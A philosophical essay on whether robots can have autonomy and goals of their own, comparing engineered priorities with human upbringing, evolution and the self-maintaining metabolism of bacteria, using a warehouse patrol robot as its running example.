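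Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, distinguish several steps beyond automatic behaviour. A robot may learn how to carry out an assigned task, choose its tasks from a set that somebody else defined, or discover possible goals and choose among them. So far, even robots that find their own tasks have worked towards a final goal that people supplied, though that goal can be as general as "be curious".

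The weak point in Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is the inference that engineered values are unsheddable. They grant that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt better ones, so it can presumably drop the worse ones too. That would make it more like Athena than like the devil's creature. They could answer that the robot must judge its values by some built-in standard that it cannot drop.

Hakli and Mäkelä's own example of human freedom is a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he has doubts, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They wonder whether a robot could do the same. But that question is about the robot's abilities, which they had agreed to grant, not its history.

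### Accounts that ignore the past

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected the whole approach. He held that if a man acts on a desire he wholeheartedly supports, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as his moral responsibility is concerned. Frankfurt required only that the man's desires be reasonably well integrated with the rest of his mind.

In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, Formosa (2021) classifies Frankfurt's account as a procedural theory. On this account, people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to have, whatever those desires are for. Beth still meets this condition after the brainwashing, as Ann does. The patrol robot doesn't meet it because it has no attitude towards its own rule, so on Frankfurt's account it lacks autonomy whoever wrote its program.

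An engineer could try to supply what is missing by giving the robot a preference for charging over patrolling and a further preference for keeping that preference. The two would be consistent because the same engineer wrote both. People often have to struggle to make their desires consistent, and their success is some evidence that the resulting desires are their own. Consistency in a designed agent is much weaker evidence, since it may only reflect the designer's work. Frankfurt could reply that being wholehearted takes more than two matching preferences, and that a robot with a mind rich enough to be wholehearted should count as autonomous, whoever built it.

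Mele's main objection to Frankfurt is a stronger version of Beth's case. Somebody implants the values of a ruthless killer overnight in a woman who has worked hard to become exceptionally kind, and she acts on them the next morning. On Frankfurt's account, she is responsible as long as her new desires are well enough integrated, which many people find hard to accept.

A similar problem arises without brainwashing. Formosa describes a much-discussed example, a 1950s housewife who endorses the idea that her husband should control her because her upbringing has left her unable to see what is wrong with it. Her desires may fit together very well.

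The philosopher John Christman offers a compromise, which Formosa also describes. On Christman's account, people act autonomously when they act on values they would not revise after learning what had influenced them. We could test a robot this way by giving it a full history of its design and seeing whether it changed its priorities. The patrol robot could not take in the information. A more capable robot might keep its priorities only because its designer had programmed it to approve of anything the designer chose. Its approval would therefore count toward autonomy only if it could have responded differently.

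### Evolution and upbringing

A standard reply to the origin argument is that people are programmed too. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019) attributes a version of it to the philosopher Steve Petersen, who defends creating robot persons to serve human needs. Petersen sees no important difference between designing a person who wants something and producing such a person through birth and upbringing. According to this parity reply, a robot's installed drives can be its own if inherited drives can be a person's own.

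Hunger is a good test because it closely resembles a robot's need to recharge. Nobody consents to it, and it begins long before a child has any control over her mind. A hunger striker can refuse to eat but cannot decide to stop being hungry. If hunger counts as an attitude of the relevant kind, it seems to be as compelled as a robot's reward function. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot avoid this comparison by pointing out that evolution is not an agent, since they accept Mele's view that compulsion can have other sources. Yet it would be strange to conclude that a person's hunger belongs to someone or something else.

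One could still distinguish having a drive from being governed by it. Hunger rarely determines what a person does for long, and a hunger striker has other values that can outweigh it. But a patrol robot that only follows battery-threshold routines has nothing that can outweigh the threshold.

Upbringing is harder to assess. The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks children get their first values by dumb luck, and concludes that how they got them makes no difference to their first responsible acts. Mele disagrees. If manipulators gave a kind little boy called Mickey nasty values overnight, it would seem unfair to blame him for being unkind the next day. One reason is that Mickey had already changed some of his behaviour after learning from its consequences, so he had helped shape the values the manipulators removed. A robot has not helped shape its values when someone first switches it on, but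 it might have after a year of learning.

Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the parity reply. They accept that outside factors may also determine human character, but say that the kind of determination is what matters. Gudmunsen (2023) points out in *Artificial Moral Agency* that this leaves the main question open. Anyone who wants to exclude designed agents but not people must explain which difference between their histories is relevant.

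### Whether intentions make the difference

The most obvious difference that might matter is that a programmer intends a robot to have its priorities, whereas evolution intends nothing. We can test this on a human being with Mele's zygote argument, which Fischer's *The Zygote Argument remixed* quotes from a 2006 book. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning its present state and laws fix everything that will happen. She knows both, so she can work out which fertilised egg to create. The egg grows into Ernie, a healthy man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks carefully, decides that a certain action is best and performs it, which brings about the event. If he has any values he cannot shed, they play no part in motivating him.

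The argument then runs as follows:

1. Because of how Diana produced the egg, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for anything.
2. In a deterministic universe, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's egg came to exist and the way any normal one does.
3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise. According to *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015), he later weakened the conclusion so that it no longer implied that determinism takes freedom away. Even if the premises established that nobody in a deterministic universe is free, they would not establish that determinism is the reason.

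The second premise resembles the parity reply, and each can lead to opposite conclusions. Someone who is sure that Ernie isn't free will conclude that ordinary people in his universe aren't either, while Fischer starts from the view that ordinary people can be free and concludes that Ernie can be too. He imagines that Ernie's parents conceived him by accident, then that they planned to have a baby, and finally that they hoped he would perform one particular action thirty years later. None of these changes seems to affect whether the adult Ernie is responsible for what he does.

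Fischer then removes the parents' intentions. At a fertility clinic, a random-number generator selects a woman, and a robot with no conscious states implants the egg. In another version, Diana sneaks into the clinic and implants the same egg, with detailed plans for the child, Ernie. Everything that follows is identical, so Fischer concludes that Ernie is equally responsible in both cases. He admits that a reader who starts with Diana's case may conclude that Ernie is responsible in neither, and calls this a stalemate.

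Gudmunsen thinks that a designer can undermine someone's autonomy but agrees that the designer's intentions are not the reason. Suppose Diana foresees that implanting the egg will also change what Ernie's mother values and does twenty years later. Diana still seems to have manipulated the mother, even though this change is only a side effect of her plan. Programming errors support the same conclusion. If the patrol robot's programmer had typed 11.8 instead of 11.5 by mistake, nobody would have intended the robot to leave at 11.8 volts, but the mistake would hardly make that threshold the robot's own.

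Gudmunsen suggests a different test, adapted from work by the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. On this test, an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of it. The causal source is the earlier cause most strongly and reliably connected with what the agent does across a range of circumstances. When a woman decides to go home, her decision is normally the causal source of her going, because she would have stayed out if she had decided to. If a kidnapper was going to take her home whatever she decided, the kidnapper's action is the causal source.

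The patrol robot fails this test. If its programmer had set the threshold at 11.7 volts, it would leave for the charger at that voltage in any building, on any night, whether or not there was a burglar at the window. Nothing that happens to the robot during its working life affects when it leaves as reliably as the programmer's choice does.

On this view, the source of a motive undermines autonomy only if that source is an agent, so a person's hunger is still their own even though evolution produced it. Design therefore usually undermines autonomy, but it need not. Gudmunsen thinks that a robot produced by an evolutionary process, or even a random one, could meet the requirement about history. But a suitable history is only one of the requirements for autonomy, so Gudmunsen would agree that a patrol robot with a randomly chosen battery threshold was not autonomous.

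Programmers, unlike evolution, can also change an agent's priorities after it is made. An owner can change a working robot's discount factor, and a manufacturer can update its software, but evolution cannot adjust a living adult's hunger. This difference is important, but it concerns who controls the robot now, not where its priorities came from. If the manufacturer went bankrupt and nobody could alter the program again, the robot would be free of that outside control, but its priorities would still have the same origin.

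### Three meanings of "hard-coded"

Calling a robot's priorities "hard-coded" can mean that another agent set them, that the robot cannot revise them, or that they serve another agent's interests. All three are true of the patrol robot's battery threshold, so they are easy to confuse. The differences are clearer in two more capable robots.

The adjusting robot can change nearly all its priorities. For instance, it may find that thieves prefer the loading bay to the windows and spend more of the night guarding the bay. But it judges every change against the goal of reducing the owner's losses, and it cannot change that goal.

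The self-revising robot starts with several basic priorities, such as limiting losses, not harming people and keeping accurate records, and it can judge each of them in light of the others. If it discovered that the owner was using its patrols to intimidate the staff, it could stop treating the owner's losses as important at all.

| Priority | Did another agent set it? | Is it impossible for the agent to revise? | Does it serve another's interests? |
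|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot's battery threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusting robot's final goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-revising robot's basic priorities | Yes, at first | No | Depends on which ones it keeps |
| Human night watchman's rounds | Yes, his employer did | No, he can resign | Yes |
| A person's hunger | No | Largely | No |

The night watchman's employer set his rounds and benefits from them, but they are not compelled in Mele's sense, because he can decide the job is no longer worth doing. So a priority is not foreign merely because another agent set it. It also matters how much of an agent's behaviour the other agent has determined. Gudmunsen gives the example of a person whose genes were altered before birth to protect against cancer. The alteration explains very little of what that person does, while the patrol robot's program explains nearly everything the robot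 does.

Whether an agent serves another's interests is also a poor test of its autonomy. A nurse who puts her patients first may still be fully autonomous. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski, whose work Gudmunsen discusses, objects to designing artificial people who find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans. The case is troubling because such a servant would find it almost impossible to choose another life, even if it could reflect on its desires. If it could easily take up another career and chose to stay, it would be much more like the nurse.

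The patrol robot may not have interests of its own to set against its owner's. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that nothing can be good or bad for a being incapable of emotions, moods or feelings such as pain. (Others look for the source of interests in systems that produce and maintain themselves.) But Mogensen also argues that such a being could be autonomous. If so, an agent can be autonomous even if its priorities do not serve its own welfare.

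The remaining question is whether the agent can revise its priorities. This ability also separates Athena from the devil's creature. The adjusting robot can revise a great deal, but only to serve one goal that its designer fixed. It is in the position Hakli and Mäkelä describe, and its flexibility only makes it better at pursuing that goal.

### Whether a robot would change its final goals

An intelligent machine might be able to change its final goals but have no reason to. Pianca and Santucci explain that, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such a machine would keep its goals because changing them would be counterproductive. Even if the adjusting robot could delete its goal, it would not, because doing so would lead to more thefts.

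Wolfhart Totschnig, whose reply Pianca and Santucci also summarise, points out that people change their final goals, and regards the ability to reconsider them as a sign of intelligence. As an agent learns more about the world, its understanding of its goals may change. Bostrom's reasoning is convincing for an agent that judges everything by a single goal, but less so for the self-revising robot, which can find that one of its basic priorities conflicts with the others. In 2022, Pianca and Santucci regarded machines that choose their own final goals as a distant prospect.

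Mogensen provides a useful check on the self-revising robot by describing an imaginary agent called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. Four conditions are together enough to make her autonomous:

- She can determine what she does by rational reflection, including judgements about what is good or what she ought to do.
- Those judgements are reasonably accurate and coherent, and she responds to them appropriately.
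- She is competent at learning about the world, her options and their likely consequences.
- She has the right kind of history. This might mean that no unsheddable values determine her behaviour as a result of processes that bypassed her control over her own mind.

Mogensen doesn't claim that any of these conditions is necessary, so an agent that fails one of them may still be autonomous. The patrol robot fails all four. The adjusting robot might do well on the third, but it fails the fourth because its goal is fixed. If the self-revising robot can shed each of its basic priorities, it meets the fourth condition even though a programmer wrote the first version of each.

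Being able to shed a priority in the relevant sense depends on the first three conditions, so the ability to edit a file would not be enough. An engineer could give the patrol robot permission to overwrite the number 11.5, but the robot has no way of forming a reason to do so. If it overwrote the number at random, the new threshold would be no more its own than the old one. A robot would have a strong claim to a priority its programmer had given it if it met all three conditions, considered the priority, and kept it for good reasons when it could have dropped it.

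The hardest remaining case is a designer who knows in advance what the robot will decide. Ernie's unsheddable values, if he has any, play no part in his action, yet Diana arranged the action before he was born. No parent could do this, but a robot's maker might come close. The maker could run thousands of copies of the self-revising robot in simulated warehouses, each with slightly different starting priorities. It could then sell only a version that always concluded, after reflection, that guarding the owner's stock mattered most. Fischer would presumably say that this selection didn't affect the robot's autonomy. The selection would matter under Gudmunsen's test if the robot's conclusion depended more reliably on the maker's choice than on the robot's own reasoning. The robot would also fail McFarland's standard, since an outsider would know enough to control it. The maker's advantage would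 shrink as the robot met people and situations missing from the simulations, because its later conclusions would depend more on what it had learned from them.

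## A living cell compared with a robot: whether motives require a system that maintains itself

A bacterium cannot reflect on its priorities or drop one of them, so it does hardly better than the patrol robot on Mogensen's conditions for autonomy. Some biologists and philosophers still hold that the bacterium, unlike the robot, has goals of its own, because it produces and maintains itself. Without sugar it eventually ceases to exist, so they think sugar matters to it, whereas a charged battery matters only to the people who want the robot to work.

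### How a bacterium finds sugar

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. If they turn one way, the cell runs forward in a fairly straight line. If they turn the other way, it tumbles and ends up facing in a random direction. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, explain that the cell compares the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration shortly before. Simplified, the rule is:

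```
if there is more sugar than a moment ago: keep swimming
otherwise: tumble
```

This is no richer than the patrol robot's program, and it can go wrong in the same way. A bacterium can swim towards a useless chemical, just as the robot can drive to a dead charger. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that bacteria swim towards some chemicals they cannot digest and ignore others that they digest readily. He concluded that they respond to whatever excites their sensors, whether or not it nourishes them.

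*Azospirillum brasilense*, another bacterium, comes close to passing a revaluation test. It ignores chemicals that resemble its food but give it no nourishment, and when researchers stop it from digesting one food, it no longer approaches that food but still approaches others. *E. coli* seems to use both this kind of control and a kind that doesn't depend on digestion. In *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) found in simulations that a simple switch can be enough to combine the two.

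Egbert and colleagues also simulated a cell that had no sensors. A catalyst inside it used energy and raw material to make more of itself, while some of the catalyst constantly broke down. The more catalyst the cell contained, the more likely it was to tumble, so it wandered when its metabolism ran slowly and tumbled in place when its metabolism ran well. When the researchers added a poison that slowed the metabolism, the cells moved away, although they could not detect the poison itself.

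An engineer could get similar behaviour from a solar robot that wanders until its charging current passes a threshold and then stops. It would leave a dim spot whatever was blocking the light. Neither the robot nor the simulated cell predicts anything, so neither has a motive in McFarland's strict sense. They differ in that the catalyst controlling the cell's swimming also keeps the cell in existence, while the robot's charging current doesn't help make its wheels, panels or processor.

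### From self-production to good and bad

The view that this difference matters grew out of the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s. Later writers extended it, and the argument now runs roughly as follows:

1. A cell's chemical reactions make its enzymes and its membrane, which in turn keep the reactions going.
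2. Every process in the cell therefore depends on at least one other process in the cell, as well as on outside conditions such as a supply of food.
3. The processes are precarious, which means that they would run down if the rest of the network stopped supporting them.
4. So the cell lasts only as long as its own activity sustains it, and it can succeed or fail at this.
5. The cell also registers whether its conditions are improving or getting worse, and adjusts what it does.
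6. Sugar is therefore good for the cell, and swimming away from it is a mistake, by a standard that comes from the cell's own need to persist.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo later added the fifth step, and he calls this ability adaptivity. Thompson (2011) agrees that self-production alone is not enough for purposes or norms. A cell that produced itself but registered nothing would keep producing itself until the process stopped. Thompson holds that bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient because sucrose is food for them and more of it is better than less.

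A candle flame shows why self-maintenance is not enough for autonomy. The flame's heat draws in the air that keeps it burning, and it can recover from a small puff of wind. In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) argue that the flame is not autonomous, because it only reacts and cannot select an action. A cell, by contrast, pumps ions out through its membrane to prevent a dangerous build-up of water pressure. Moreno and colleagues require both constitutive processes, which produce the cell, and interactive processes, which control its exchanges with its surroundings.

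### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) use a similar distinction in *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal* to sort definitions of autonomy from artificial life research. A system has behavioural autonomy if it can interact stably or flexibly with its surroundings, even if a designer decided what the system is. It has constitutive autonomy only if it produces and sustains its own identity as a distinct thing. Most robots easily meet many of the behavioural definitions. The constitutive definition is more precise, but Froese and colleagues admit that it applies mainly to actual organisms.

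One option is to treat self-production and abilities such as route planning as separate dimensions. Coddington's rover would then rank well above a bacterium in planning and far below it in producing itself. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke make constitutive autonomy and adaptivity necessary for an artificial agent, which would exclude the rover however well it planned.

Whether the patrol robot has any constitutive autonomy depends on whether such autonomy comes in degrees. Varela thought it does not, because a system either produces itself or doesn't. Froese and colleagues contrast this with the view of the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who measures autonomy by how much a system contributes to its own persistence. The patrol robot has a little constitutive autonomy on Bickhard's view, because driving to the charger keeps it running, but none on Varela's.

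### Following laws and making them

In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (2007), Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that a system whose identity a designer fully specifies, and which cannot regenerate itself, "can only follow the laws contained in its design". Learning doesn't remove this constraint, because a robot that learns will still eventually reach a limit its designer imposed on what it can become. An organism has limits too, but they result partly from its own activity.

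Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, also distinguishes systems that regulate themselves from systems that make their own laws. The patrol robot regulates its voltage, but its limits of 11.5 and 14.0 volts come from its program. Smithers thought that robots would need to make their own laws because they will often meet new situations in the places where people live. These places have a stable large-scale structure, but their details change unpredictably.

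Di Paolo and Iizuka see a problem with trying to meet the demand by giving the robot a part that sets its goals, and they built a simulated agent to illustrate it. The agent moved left and right beneath falling shapes. When a signal was 0, it caught circles and avoided diamonds, and when the signal was 1, it did the opposite. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. They then connected a small oscillating circuit that set the signal according to the circuit's phase and what the agent detected. The agent now appeared to change its mind, catching a circle on one occasion and avoiding an identical one on the next.

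Di Paolo and Iizuka point out that the circuit could just as well have been in another room, operating the agent by remote control. In their view, such a module replaces the human controller without making the agent autonomous. This criticism also applies to the rover's conserve-energy motivation and the Nao's formula for hunger, because both are variables that control the rest of the machine.

This argument may also count against humans, because part of the human brain regulates hunger and one could imagine that part in another room too. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulating subsystem that is partly independent of the metabolism, so a separate regulator cannot in itself be the fault. Di Paolo and Iizuka would presumably answer that the brain and the body keep each other alive, whereas the oscillating circuit and the shape-catcher would each keep working if they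 were disconnected.

Di Paolo and Iizuka also tried a different design, in which a simulated robot could approach either of two lights. Its neural connections changed whenever the activity of its artificial neurons left certain ranges, and each light had its own set of ranges. They wanted the robot to prefer one light for a while but still be able to switch to the other. No single part stored the preference. They regard this as a better model of autonomy but not as an autonomous agent, because they had designed the ranges.

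### Whether recharging could be the robot's own goal

Haselager is more willing to credit robots with goals of their own. Besides discussing what roboticists and philosophers mean by autonomy, he asks what makes an agent's goals its own. According to a 2007 post on the Institutional Robotics blog, he answers that a robot owns the goals that arise from its body and control system's continuing attempt to maintain homeostasis. In the post's example, a robot that regulates its energy has a goal of its own, even though it did not choose that goal and is not free to ignore it.

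On Haselager's answer, recharging is a better candidate than patrolling for a goal of the robot's own, because patrolling serves the owner while recharging keeps the robot's own voltage within limits. However, the post reports a further condition, that the goal must matter to the system's success or failure. When the patrol robot stops in an aisle with a flat battery, the owner's plans have clearly failed, but it is less clear that anything has gone wrong for the robot.

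A simplified calculation shows how a flat robot differs from a starved cell. Suppose the cell's condition depends on its stock of a catalyst, as in Egbert and colleagues' simulation. Then

change in catalyst = (rate of production on the available food − rate of breakdown) × catalyst present

change in charge = charging current − current used

Suppose a cell has 1,000 catalyst molecules and loses half of them every hour without food. After ten hours it has about one left. Once that molecule breaks down, the production rate in the first equation is zero, and no amount of sugar can restart production. The robot's charging current does not depend on how much charge it already has. If its battery goes flat and a technician connects it to a 2-amp charger for an hour, it gains 2 amp-hours and can go back on patrol with the same memory and the same rule.

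The contrast between cells and robots is not perfect. Deep discharge can ruin a battery, and any neglected robot will rust, while some bacteria survive famine as spores and resume activity years later. But a cell's work replaces the parts it loses, whereas a robot's work does nothing to prevent its decay and usually wears it out faster. A motor on a shelf may well outlast the same motor in a working robot. Even the living bacteria in EcoBot-II's fuel cells did nothing to repair its wheels and circuits.

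*The Embodied Hijack* (2026) treats vulnerability to damage, depletion and death as the basis of meaningful action. Lewis and Cañamero's Nao robot could "die" only under the rules of the experiment, and the same machine was ready for another run after each "death". By this standard, its simulated hunger could guide its behaviour even though its survival was not at stake.

### A robot that rebuilds its own parts

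Suppose an engineer modifies the patrol robot so that it can repair itself. At first it replaces worn gears with spares, which makes it more self-sufficient, but a supplier still makes its parts. Next it melts down old parts and prints new ones, including parts for the printer. If the parts last for decades, the robot could stop printing for a year without harm. Finally, the engineer switches to materials that wear out within days. The robot must now keep replacing its parts to continue existing, and it needs its charger in something like the way a cell needs food.

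Di Paolo and Iizuka's objection, as they state it, does not apply to this last robot, because the robot can regenerate itself. They explicitly allow for artificial autonomy, and think a designer could set up the right conditions for a system to form instead of specifying the system. They also do not require the system to make all its own material, since they think an identity could sustain itself at the level of behaviour.

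Even if the robot copied the 11.5 threshold every time it rebuilt its memory, the engineer would still have chosen that number, and the robot would still leave for the charger without evaluating anything. A robot that rebuilt its body would have something to lose from a bad threshold, but rebuilding would not enable it to find a better one.

With artificial evolution, a designer could leave more of a robot's behaviour open. Di Paolo and Iizuka compare a robot built to approach a green light when its battery is low with one that evolves to keep its battery charged by any means, and with one that evolves to explore indefinitely. The designer specifies less each time, but they warn that evolution may then produce only a mediocre solution. In an experiment they describe, simulated robots had to learn whether a light marked a goal. Instead, the robots evolved to take a fixed route, such as always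 turning left, and found the goal half the time. They learned only after the experimenters temporarily rewarded them for approaching the light. More autonomous behaviour may therefore take more design work.

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose giving machines an overriding goal of self-preservation, modelled on homeostasis. They expect other goals to follow from it, and hope these would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed" (quoted in Science News, *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*). The lesser goals might arise that way, but the origin argument would still apply to self-preservation itself if a designer installed it as an instruction. The constitutive view would apply only if the robot had a body that really depended on self-preservation.

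Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, think it unlikely that any machine will pass. They argue that an AI agent could not maintain or reproduce itself or generate its own material, and that its apparent agency belongs to the people who made it. Engineers might overcome the first limitation, but the paper's more basic claim is that software can run on different hardware, whereas an organism's functions are inseparable from the particular materials it is made of. If so, even the self-printing robot would fail. But Soto and Sonnenschein infer this from the fact that every known agent is alive, which is weak evidence about machines nobody has built.

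Other recent work leaves the possibility open. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) counts any system as living if it has self-production, agency and open-ended adaptation, whatever its mechanism. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025) looks for the beginnings of such a system in simulated grids that start with no bodies or sensors, only cells that follow local rules. It searches for rules under which a moving pattern forms, holds together and recovers from disturbances. Such a pattern is precarious within its grid, though Froese and colleagues note that some researchers deny that anything computational can produce itself in the required sense.

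### Being alive and having a motive

Critics can accept everything about how a cell persists and still deny that it wants anything. A puddle lasts only while enough rain falls, but nobody thinks it has a motive for attracting rain. Defenders can answer that a puddle neither makes itself nor regulates anything. It is harder to explain why doing both should amount to caring about the result. Varela and the biologist Andreas Weber interpreted self-maintenance as self-affirmation, drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that living things are concerned for their own existence. Barrett questions whether precariousness provides grounds for "positive self-valuing".

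If defenders appeal to adaptivity instead, critics can reply that the patrol robot also registers worsening conditions and responds to them. Defenders answer that a falling voltage isn't worse for the robot itself, because only the owner's purposes make it worse. In their argument, self-production is supposed to supply the system's own standard of better and worse, and adaptivity brings its behaviour into line with that standard. Neither requires the system to evaluate the consequences of its options, so a bacterium could have a goal of its own in Haselager's sense without having a motive in McFarland's.

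*Generative models of living development* (2026) distinguishes agentic functionality, agency-like organisation and genuine agency, which critics accuse the view of confusing. A system has agentic functionality if it coordinates sensing and action in relation to internal variables or goals. Agency-like organisation also requires self-maintenance, norms and an individual history. Genuine agency, in the paper's strict sense, requires good evidence of a first-person perspective. Synthetic systems can achieve the first two, but whether any could achieve the third remains open. A patrol robot plausibly has a minimal form of agentic functionality. A bacterium has much of what agency-like organisation requires, but nobody has established that it has a point of view.

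### Whether a bacterium should outrank a planner

The constitutive view also implies that *E. coli* may have goals of its own while the self-revising warehouse robot has none, since the robot doesn't make its own circuits. This ranking is strange because the robot can discover that its patrols harm the staff and stop them, while the bacterium may swim towards a chemical it cannot digest.

Froese and colleagues' two dimensions make the result less stark, since the robot can have far more behavioural autonomy than the bacterium. But this doesn't settle which dimension matters for owning a goal, and other accounts favour the robot. Wheeler understands self-governance in machines as control over oneself or some aspect of one's activity, which doesn't depend on being alive. Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* concerns the capacity to decide what one's goal will be, which the self-revising robot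 has and a bacterium lacks. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, treats the life-based account as one of several, alongside those based on reasons, the physiology of control and observed behaviour. Bacteria may also count as agents on these other accounts. The philosopher Tyler Burge, for example, counts some single-celled organisms as primitive agents because the whole organism coordinates their behaviour.

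Human motives are a further problem for the view that motives depend on self-maintenance, since people write novels, go on hunger strike and die for causes. Di Paolo and Iizuka reply that metabolism makes such motives possible but doesn't determine them. Habits and social relationships can also sustain themselves, and can give a person something to preserve besides a body. They also describe how new goals arise in idle moments, as when someone puts down a page, hears a car horn, looks out of the window, notices the neglected garden and decides to work on it. The patrol robot has no such moments, because it always switches directly between its two activities.

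This reply makes the view more plausible for people but weaker as a reason for excluding machines. If a self-sustaining pattern of habits can be enough, a robot might develop one without growing its own parts, as Di Paolo and Iizuka accept. They would need to show that the planner's priorities do not already sustain one another in a similar way, but it is hard to tell from their definition how a set of values that support each other would differ from a habit.

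### Organisms inherit their organisation too

A bacterium does not design itself. It inherits its membrane, enzymes and genes, including the instructions for its sugar receptors, when its parent cell divides. The parity reply therefore also applies to the objection that a robot receives its organisation from outside. If that prevents a robot from having goals of its own, it should also prevent a bacterium from having them.

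Defenders disagree about how to respond. Soto and Sonnenschein make inheritance part of what an organism is. Organisms come from earlier organisms, whereas flames arise spontaneously and machines have no such ancestry. Moreno and colleagues call Maturana and Varela's concept of autopoiesis "a-historical" because it describes only how a system's parts produce one another now. Moreno's group thinks a theory of autonomy should include history, but adds that if people ever made a truly autonomous system, it would matter less that the system was artificial than that it was alive.

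The two responses differ on a cell assembled in a laboratory, molecule by molecule, to be identical to a natural *E. coli*. Soto and Sonnenschein require ancestry, so they would exclude it, at least until it divided, although it would starve exactly as a natural one would. Di Paolo and Iizuka could accept it, because it would regenerate itself once assembled. That seems the better answer if the point is that sugar matters to a cell because the cell depends on it. But accepting the cell also means that self-production does not answer the origin argument as Hakli and Mäkelä understand it. The chemist could have chosen how strongly the cell responds to sugar, and its daughters would inherit that sensitivity.
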